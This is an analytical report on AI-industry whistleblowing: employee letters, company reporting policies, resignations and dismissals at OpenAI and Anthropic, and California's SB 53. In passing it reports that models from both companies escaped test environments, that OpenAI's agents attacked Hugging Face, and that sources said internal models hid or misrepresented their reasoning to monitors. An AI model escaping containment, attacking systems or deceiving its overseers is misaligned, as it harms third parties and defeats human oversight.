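*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's message, with thirteen signatories. Eleven worked or had worked at OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Seven people signed by name. The six who signed anonymously were the four who still worked at OpenAI and two who had left it. Of the five signatories who still had jobs at a frontier developer, only Nanda gave his name, and his employer was not the one in the news.

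They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. Ruth has the same difficulty. (The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill of May 2025, would narrow the gap.) Meanwhile, the companies knew a great deal about their systems' capabilities and weaknesses but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell anyone else.

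The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. No agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through vested equity.
2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise risks with those same recipients and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets.
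4. No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories attached conditions to the principle on publishing confidential information. Staff should not release such information unnecessarily, and once a company had an adequate anonymous process, they should use it before going to the public. Until then, they would stay free to go to the public directly. A company could therefore make leaks less likely by building a good channel, and the signatories presumably intended that incentive. They didn't explain who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If Ruth submitted her table anonymously and a committee read it carefully but still approved the release, her managers would think the process had worked, while Ruth would see a model she considers dangerous going out on schedule.

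An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". Anthropic and Google did not immediately respond to Verma and Tiku. Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests at New York University, told TechRepublic that open letters from staff achieve little without public support. She also doubted that big companies would accept such terms and enforce them.

### A complaint about contracts

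On 1 July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They alleged, as quoted in a letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), that OpenAI's non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the commission, that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that staff had to give up the payments Congress offers to whistleblowers. These allegations all concerned contract terms, and the commission had a rule against contracts that obstruct reports to it. No agency had the job of hearing complaints about a dangerous model. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to stop disclosures to regulators.

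OpenAI gave a fuller answer to five senators on 31 July, saying that its employee handbook allowed reports to any government agency and that it had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024. If so, the company had part of what the right-to-warn letter's second principle required three months before the letter was published. Senator Warren's office then asked questions that would also matter to an employee deciding whether to trust the line: how many reports it had received, how many had reached the board, whether anyone had suffered for making one, and whether the handbook or the employment contract would prevail if they conflicted.

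Her office also observed that OpenAI's staff seemed to have aired safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. Leike, for example, complained within days of GPT-4o's release. A warning that late can't delay the model, but it can damage the company's reputation or correct the record. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in Bing in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then changed its account after a former OpenAI employee reported it and journalists followed up.

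Saunders disclosed things that only an insider could know in his Senate testimony on 17 September. He said that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that the superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He asked for legal protection and a clear point of contact for whistleblowers, and for mandatory third-party testing before and after release.

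In August, he and Kokotajlo had also written to the state senator sponsoring SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models. OpenAI opposed the bill, and they told the senator that its complaints did "not seem in good faith". Under the old exit terms, a former employee who had signed could have lost all their vested equity for sending that letter. The governor still vetoed the bill. Legislators had heard from people with inside knowledge, and some believed them, but the warning failed at the last of the five steps.

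### What the developers had adopted by late 2026

The fullest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine developers and draws on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, scored 29 features of each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. It gave a zero where it had no information, so a zero may mean that a company has a protection but did not disclose it. The table gives the five American developers' scores on the features closest to the letter's four principles.

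| Feature (score out of 10) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement and secrecy terms can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous reporting with two-way contact | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for public disclosure as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
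| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek and Z.ai averaged 0, and Alibaba and Mistral 0.5.

The developers have made the most progress on ending non-disparagement clauses, but some remain. OpenAI retreated from such clauses, and Anthropic renounced them in severance agreements in July 2024. Google's 9 now looks generous, because in October 2026 two researchers who had resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work revealed that their British contracts forbade criticism of the company for life. One of them, Andreas Kirsch, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it had no exemption for legally protected disclosures. Google told staff on 30 October that it would not enforce the clause against people who left, and soon afterwards said that new hires' contracts no longer included the restriction after departure. Existing contracts did not change,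 according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. British law already voids such a clause where it would block a protected disclosure, but one employee feared that the clause would intimidate colleagues even if no court would uphold it.

Meta enforced an arbitration clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, after she published a critical memoir. The clause barred her from promoting the book. Transformer reports that she appeared on stage in London and mimed sealed lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

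Several companies now let staff complain anonymously, but mostly to the company itself. OpenAI's January policy (OpenAI, 2026) promises that its Integrity Line hides a reporter's identity and lets the company write back, which is hard to reconcile with the table's zero for two-way reporting. The compliance team reviews each safety concern with relevant experts. It can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people have already made the decision. In Ruth's case, those people could well be the managers who saw her table and went ahead. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation.

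Anthropic's anonymous channel covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safeguards for dangerous models. Reports go to the executive in charge of that policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry. An employee who thought Anthropic was following its policy and still releasing something dangerous might have to use its general forum for safety suggestions, which the company doesn't describe as anonymous. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was developing an anonymous route for reporting catastrophic risks, with reports ultimately going to its own governance staff and executives. xAI has published no whistleblowing policy, though it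 says its staff may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies.

The thirteen also wanted staff to be able to approach an independent organisation with relevant expertise. OpenAI allows its staff to report to any public authority without telling the company first, and names the California attorney general as a contact for catastrophic safety issues. But it lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including the press, as misconduct. In early October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers*, a spokesperson said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. Nobody has disclosed what they shared. The letter's third principle would not have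 protected them if it was a trade secret. But if it was a test result like Ruth's, OpenAI dismissed them for taking it to the kind of organisation the letter named.

No developer has publicly adopted the fourth principle in full. OpenAI mentions protection for public disclosure only in an appendix for the European Union, where the law requires it in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public. Google's 10 comes from a survey answer, because Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. The 10 is hard to reconcile with a contract that forbade criticism for life.

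By June 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published whistleblowing policies, and Anthropic's left misconduct unrelated to its Responsible Scaling Policy to other, unpublished policies. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit terms, and Anthropic followed in December 2025. AIWI credits Anthropic with being the first to publish without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. That seems slightly generous, since in September 2025 California had passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. OpenAI revised its policy on 12 January 2026, eleven days after SB 53 took effect. The Information presented the revision as OpenAI outdoing Anthropic, which would be a small example of rivals competing to treat dissenters well, but the law may explain the timing at least as well. Both companies had lobbied against laws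 with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

A published policy also doesn't show how a company treats people who report concerns. None of the nine developers publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, which draws on interviews and an anonymous survey of insiders, many did not know or trust their employer's reporting system. One expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI also notes that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. That is partly because an employer is unlikely to retaliate against someone it doesn't know has complained, but Ruth would still be right to find the figure discouraging.

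### Did it matter that rivals existed?

Leike and Schulman both left OpenAI to join another frontier developer, Anthropic. Leike's case fits the argument's first premise best. He criticised OpenAI in public and was working on the same problem at Anthropic less than two weeks later. We can't tell whether he would have kept quiet if there had been no other developer to join. Sutskever's new company also depended on competition, since it needed investors willing to fund another developer and a market he was free to enter.

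The people who took the biggest risks relied least on rival companies. Kokotajlo refused the agreement, spoke to journalists, signed the letter and lobbied for a law without taking a job at a competitor. Saunders did most of the same and also testified. They could probably have found such jobs, and knowing that may have made it easier to speak. But both thought the problem extended well beyond OpenAI, and Saunders testified that the incentives to put speed first applied to the entire industry. Someone who believes that could get a salary and interesting work at a competitor, but would still face what he objects to. *Gambling with our lives* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon accused both OpenAI and Anthropic when he resigned in September 2026, so moving from one to the other would hardly have addressed his complaint.

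Money seems to have mattered more, although whether people could afford the loss didn't by itself determine who spoke out. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth, while others who had more money outside the company may have signed the exit agreement he refused. Equity had also helped the company in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to quit unless Altman returned. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* lists the millions their shares might be worth among the reasons.

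Publicity protected those who came after Kokotajlo, because once Altman had publicly promised never to take anyone's vested equity, taking it from a named critic would have been very embarrassing. Five former OpenAI employees signed the letter by name two and a half weeks after that promise. It evidently didn't reassure everyone, since two other former employees withheld their names. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI also stayed anonymous, even though they were in one of the labour markets where employers compete hardest for staff.

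Competition from rival companies may have mattered more to OpenAI's managers than to its critics. The company gave way on its exit terms within a week, but not on the critics' main complaint, that it put products ahead of safety. By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of its AGI-safety staff had left by August. The exit terms threatened everyone who held equity, including engineers with no worries about AI, and any of them could have taken a job elsewhere, whereas only a few dozen people worked on AGI safety. We would expect this difference if, as Wiblin thinks, companies listen because they fear losing talent. But rewriting a contract is much easier than slowing down a product, and OpenAI also faced bad press and possible legal trouble over the contract, so the episode doesn't show how much competition for staff contributed to OpenAI's decision to change the terms.

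## When has leaving, or threatening to leave, changed a laboratory's course?

OpenAI's retreat over its exit terms had several possible causes, as did changes in other episodes. For each episode, we ask what staff did, whether they needed another employer to do it, what changed afterwards, and what else could explain the change. We count only decisions by a company or a government as changes, because headlines often don't lead to any.

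By that standard, two episodes stand out. In November 2023 OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and got their chief executive back. In 2025 OpenAI gave up the central part of a plan that some former employees had asked two state attorneys general to stop. The staff relied on having another employer to go to, and the former employees relied on officials who could refuse permission for the plan.

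| Episode | What staff did | Part played by another employer | Decision that followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founding, 2021 | Left OpenAI and founded a competitor | They created one | None known at OpenAI | – |
| Threat to leave OpenAI, November 2023 | Most staff threatened to go | Microsoft offered everyone a job | Altman returned | Pressure from investors and Microsoft |
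| Appeal over OpenAI's restructuring, April 2025 | Former staff wrote to two attorneys general | None | The nonprofit kept control | The officials' own reviews, other opponents |
| Mrinank Sharma's resignation, February 2026 | Left Anthropic with a public letter | None | None known | – |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI staff asked employers to refuse military terms | Anthropic had already refused | OpenAI made its own agreement | Government pressure |
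| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Staff asked for ways to slow development | None needed | Some delays and outside evaluators | Hacks by the companies' own models |
| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Left Anthropic and accused two developers | He had already moved once | None clearly due to him | The same hacks, bills already under way |

### Leaving to found a competitor

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several colleagues quit to found Anthropic in 2021. They promised an approach to AI development more centred on safety than their competitors', according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. They needed investors and a market that a new developer could enter, but not an existing rival to hire them.

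Nothing suggests that OpenAI slowed down because Anthropic's founders left, and it released ChatGPT in 2022. Their departure had a larger effect on the choices of the people who stayed, because OpenAI's safety staff could now do similar work for a different employer, as Leike and Schulman chose to do in 2024. But the departure also fits Hirschman's worry that easy exit removes the people most likely to object from inside. A few of the founders might have supported the board against Altman in 2023 had they stayed.

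The founders may also have sped up the development they worried about. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit around the end of August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing the frontier itself and by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and gradually came to want progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

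Zarkesh thinks the founding premise makes that shift hard to resist. If employees believe their company is the most responsible, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That reason weakens if they start to think better of its competitors, so they have an incentive to keep distrusting them. He doesn't accuse his former colleagues of bad faith, and he credits the company with valuable safety research and raising awareness of AI's risks. He also can't show how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic. But if he is right, people who leave in protest and found a new lab give the next dissenter somewhere to go, but also add to the pressure that drove them out.

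### The threat to move to Microsoft

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. By Monday most of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise join Altman at a new Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, and Altman was back by the middle of the week.

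No other episode depended so heavily on another employer. Microsoft could hire the whole workforce at once, and colleagues would still be working together on the same problems, so each signatory gave up little by signing. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what any one of them believed about Altman, just as a resignation is less informative when jobs are plentiful. But having somewhere to go made the threat stronger, since the directors could easily believe that people would leave.

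A threat to leave is also more effective when many employees make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that changing course would cost a company 1,000 and replacing each employee who leaves would cost it 50. The company would let one employee leave rather than change course, and would change course only if it expected more than 20 to leave. OpenAI's directors faced a threat signed by more than 700 people. Even if nine in ten were bluffing, about 70 would have left.

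The board also faced pressure from people outside the staff. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, so the directors risked losing their main partner. Investors wanted Altman back. Employees had expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his absence put that sale in doubt. The directors also explained their decision poorly, which gave undecided employees little reason to side with them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, later signed the letter against it.

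The OpenAI employees who signed the threat to leave wanted their chief executive restored, and they did not ask the company to handle safety differently. Three safety-minded directors lost their seats as a result. A mass threat to leave serves whatever most of the staff want, and safety staff are a small minority. By Kokotajlo's later count, about 30 people at OpenAI worked on AGI safety, roughly 4 percent of the workforce that could have signed. If all 30 had threatened to leave over a dangerous release, the company would have had to weigh losing them against the wishes of about 740 colleagues, many of whom stood to gain from the release.

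### An appeal to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which kept control of the company later formed under it. In 2025 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended that control. It needed permission from the attorney general of California, who oversees charitable assets in the state, and from the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

On 23 April more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked both attorneys general to halt OpenAI's restructuring, demand transparency and ensure that the nonprofit stayed in control. They argued that the restructuring would violate the duty owed to the nonprofit's beneficiaries, the public, and strip the attorneys general of their power to protect those beneficiaries (Goldman 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). Less than two weeks earlier, twelve former employees had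 asked a federal judge for permission to make similar points in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Five people took part in both efforts, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, who had also signed the right-to-warn letter.

The former OpenAI staff didn't need a rival employer for any of this, and having one would probably have hurt them. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the new structure would resemble Anthropic's, and added that some of these former employees now worked there. The group answered that none of the former OpenAI staff who had signed worked at Anthropic. Such a remark is useful to the company because readers may discount a complaint from someone whose new employer gains if the old one is held back. Joining a rival protects a dissenter's income, but it also makes it easy for her former managers to question her motives.

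On 5 May, twelve days after the letter, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. A revised restructuring went ahead in October 2025 with both officials' consent. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit held about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint the directors. The former employees thus got their most important request, although the restructuring was not halted and the nonprofit's formal control matters only to the extent that the directors are willing to use it.

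The former employees most likely strengthened a case that was already under way. The attorneys general would have had to review the plan even if no former employee had written to them. Musk was suing, and two weeks before the letter a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labour groups had urged the state to halt the plan. OpenAI also had to finish by the end of the year to secure all of a $40 billion funding round, so it had a strong reason to offer something the officials would accept. The former employees could contribute inside knowledge that the other opponents lacked, of what OpenAI had told its staff about the nonprofit's purpose. In terms of the five steps, they had found an audience able to act, which most of the other dissenters in this history lacked.

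### Two resignations in one week

Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team since its creation in early 2025, resigned in February 2026. He had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter their users. In a letter to colleagues, which he also posted publicly, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of interconnected crises. He added that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

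PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* reports that Sharma planned to study poetry, return to Britain and become "invisible" for a while. He was not going to a competitor. The article's writer also joked that his shares might have just vested. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". It does not identify any decision at Anthropic that Sharma thought was wrong.

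Sharma's departure is not known to have led to any decision by Anthropic. Later that month the company removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh lists that commitment among the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure. There is no sign that the change was connected to Sharma's departure. His successor and former colleagues may have learned more from him than the public did, but they haven't said so.

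Zoë Hitzig, who resigned from OpenAI in the same week, wrote in the New York Times that people tell chatbots about their medical fears and relationship problems, and that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. Her complaint had a ready audience because Anthropic had just made a similar point in a Super Bowl commercial attacking OpenAI's advertising plans. Altman had disputed the commercial's claims the week before she resigned, and had defended advertising as a way to keep ChatGPT free. No change to OpenAI's advertising plans is known to have followed her resignation.

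### Letters from people who stayed

Also in February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed the open letter *We Will Not Be Divided*. The Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on the military use of its models, and Anthropic had refused. The signatories wanted their own employers to refuse such demands too, particularly demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

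The signatories needed Anthropic's example, though not jobs there. They could point to another frontier developer that had refused and accepted the consequences, which made it harder for their managers to claim that refusal was impossible. But competition also helped the Pentagon. As the letter's title suggests, the signatories feared that officials would play the companies off against each other. Within days, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said kept limits on both uses. Google later made the deal over which Alex Turner resigned. The signatories may have influenced the wording of these agreements, but they did not get the common refusal they had asked for.

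The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, was broader. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed it, calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Nobody had to leave their job to sign. Competition may still have made signing safer, because a company that punished signatories would have looked worse than rivals that did not.

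Several later decisions went in the direction the signatories wanted. Anthropic delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the first and longest stage in building a model. It also moved a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety and let outside evaluators work inside the company. Zarkesh credits Anthropic for all three decisions and praises OpenAI for publishing how well its successive models predict text, a measure of progress that developers usually keep confidential. Altman endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits. Korbak and colleagues say that Jasmine Wang, one of the three, coined the term "pacing", and by September Amodei was using it in an essay.

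The companies had other reasons to act. That summer, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and OpenAI's had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. A company would probably pause some of its work after such an incident even if its staff had not written a letter. Nolan describes the pauses as partly a response to growing concern, which included the July letter, but the companies paused while they investigated the hacks. On 28 August, only weeks after the letter, OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than anything it had released.

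The companies could also ignore the letter without losing much, since Nolan mentions no threat to leave. With the invented figures above, a credible threat from 21 of the 394 OpenAI signatories, about 5 percent, would have been enough to change the company's course. Many signatories presumably made no threat because they thought they could do more good by staying, and a researcher who suspects that her replacement will care less about safety has a reason to keep her job.

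### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon did research on pretraining at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. He resigned in September after four months there, saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that he was leaving the industry. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't taken in what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were locked in a race to get there first.

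He also gave up his Anthropic equity. The shares begin to vest after six months, and he left two months too soon to receive any, he told Axios (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). PC Gamer's writer had joked that Sharma waited for his shares, but nobody could say that of him. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which may have made the loss easier to bear. At an event at Stanford University in November, he called that stake "blood money" and said that he liked money. People mocked him for it, and a few days later he promised to give the full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He criticised OpenAI even though the stake gave him a financial reason not to.

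Two people who still worked at Anthropic made Coxon's warning easier to believe. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct, that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10 percent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Coxon was a young researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, and readers who doubted him could now check his account against those of people who knew the company better. Anthropic had long advertised its concern about such risks, which presumably made it awkward to punish Hubinger and Marks for expressing the same concern.

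By 10 September Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported that lawmakers responded more widely than they had to earlier warnings from AI staff. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and some Republicans joined them, including Anna Paulina Luna, who asked for a special session of the House on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development.

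Few of that week's decisions can be traced to Coxon, though. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after the post, but the legislature must have passed it earlier. In July, six members of the House had proposed security audits, and the Senate majority leader had said he had been working on a bill for quite a while. Senator Josh Hawley did write to OpenAI that week, but he asked about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI came out in favour of mandatory national rules, but that too came after its own agents had caused trouble. At the end of September, six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to regulate themselves. Coxon may well have made all of this move faster, but without him politicians would still have had the hacks to respond to.

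Coxon's critics thought he had made action harder by leaving out the details. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he named no project to shut down or law to pass, and supplied no emails or screenshots. The journalist Ian Krietzberg said Coxon was not blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing the companies kept private. Coxon had told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. By November he was demanding that Anthropic refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, and he thought only political action would slow the companies down.

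Forlini's criticism is fair up to a point, but she also saw an advantage in his vagueness. If one researcher can speak up without proof, others may find it easier to do the same. Researchers also have a legal reason to stay vague, because publishing internal emails would probably breach their contracts, while saying publicly that they fear extinction usually would not.

### October and November 2026

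On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Wang. Three weeks earlier, Balesni had posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans, and Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes both posts.

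OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account. The three deny breaking any rules and say they dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*). OpenAI replied that it had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries its full statement). Outsiders can't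 yet judge between the two accounts.

Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined OpenAI, and all three could probably find work at another developer. That makes dismissal less harmful to them, but it didn't prevent it. In the model of Ruth's decision, competitors raise the value of her outside option but may not change the chance that she loses her job. Colleagues will have noticed which kind of conduct preceded the dismissals. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, someone with a worrying test result might now hesitate to show it to an outside expert, and post a general warning instead.

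In their letter, the three asked OpenAI not to use their dismissal as an excuse to abandon its promise to bring in outside safety assessors. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising the contracts. By mid-November it had what Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* called "somewhat embedded evaluators". OpenAI had made the promise before the three wrote their letter, so at most they made it harder to break.

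David Robinson also left OpenAI that autumn, after three and a half years. He had helped draft its preparedness framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He wrote in the Atlantic that the company released systems first and strengthened the safeguards when problems emerged. He suggested a general remedy, that advanced AI needs precautions more like those in nuclear power and aviation, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports. He thought he should have stayed and fought to change the culture, but that the pace inside the company made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI answered that it already pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.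 No change of policy is known to have followed.

Others spoke anonymously without leaving. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who described arguments inside the two companies over whether to release their most powerful models, or to train new ones at all. Some researchers said the most advanced internal models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. The sources supplied more of the substance that Forlini had found lacking in Coxon's post, though readers had to trust Mills about who they were. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

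Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. His complaint suggests that eleven weeks of public alarm since Coxon's post had not yet persuaded Congress to act.

### The cases nobody hears about

All these episodes became public, which distorts any count of successes. If an employee privately threatens to resign and her manager gives in, she keeps her job and has no reason to call a journalist. She is more likely to go public if the manager refuses.

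Suppose 100 safety staff at various companies each tell a manager that they will leave unless a release is delayed. The managers agree in 30 cases. Of the other 70 employees, 50 stay and 20 leave, four of them publicly. A newspaper reader sees four resignations and no delays, and concludes that threatening to leave never works, although it worked 30 percent of the time. If the managers had refused all 100, the reader might have seen five or six resignations and drawn the same conclusion, so the two situations can't be distinguished from the public record.

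The same goes for objections made without any threat. Before OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments, employees had raised concerns with executives about security and model monitoring, according to a New York Times report summarised in Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. Their warnings became news after the escape. If executives elsewhere listened to a similar warning and fixed the problem in time, the people who gave it probably still work there, and nobody outside has heard of them.

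## What does the law protect?

If the OpenAI employees who warned their executives about security before the company's agents broke out had gone to the government instead, American law might not have protected them. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider a nearly identical case, in which an employee foresees the attack on Hugging Face and reports the danger to a government body. They find the employee's legal position unclear. The United States has no general whistleblower statute. Congress has protected private-sector workers in one area at a time, such as securities fraud or aviation safety. Most states protect only people who report a violation of law, and a weak test environment may not break any law.

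Legislators have begun to fill this gap by letting employees report some dangers that break no law. The new laws and bills differ in whom they cover, how sure an employee must be, and what she gets if she wins her case. Very few protect an employee who goes to the press.

### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for a disclosure or to use a contract to prevent one. The statutory text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the state's transparency rules for frontier AI or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate.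 The list doesn't include journalists or outside experts.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It is not yet clear how broadly this applies. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by LawAI, a group that studies AI law, suggests that it could cover everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can count as a critical safety incident. It could also cover only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide, and the employee in that case will have spoken up before knowing whether she was covered.

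Critics say the definition leaves out too many people. Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees, and San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry. LawAI adds that developers rely on contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses and run safety evaluations, so the final text excludes some of the people most likely to see a bad result first. In the definition's defense, the employees who handle safety incidents are usually the best judges of them, and any employee can still report a violation of law, including SB 53. However, an engineer outside the safety team who notices something dangerous but lawful has no clear protection for reporting it.

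The definition of catastrophic risk is even narrower. The model must create a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths doesn't qualify, and neither does a human-directed cyberattack of any size. An employee with a strange test result would have to estimate how many people the model could kill before she knew whether the law protected her.

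Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation case. LawAI notes that someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry, and whose name then gets out, may therefore have used the channel as the law intended and still have no claim under it.

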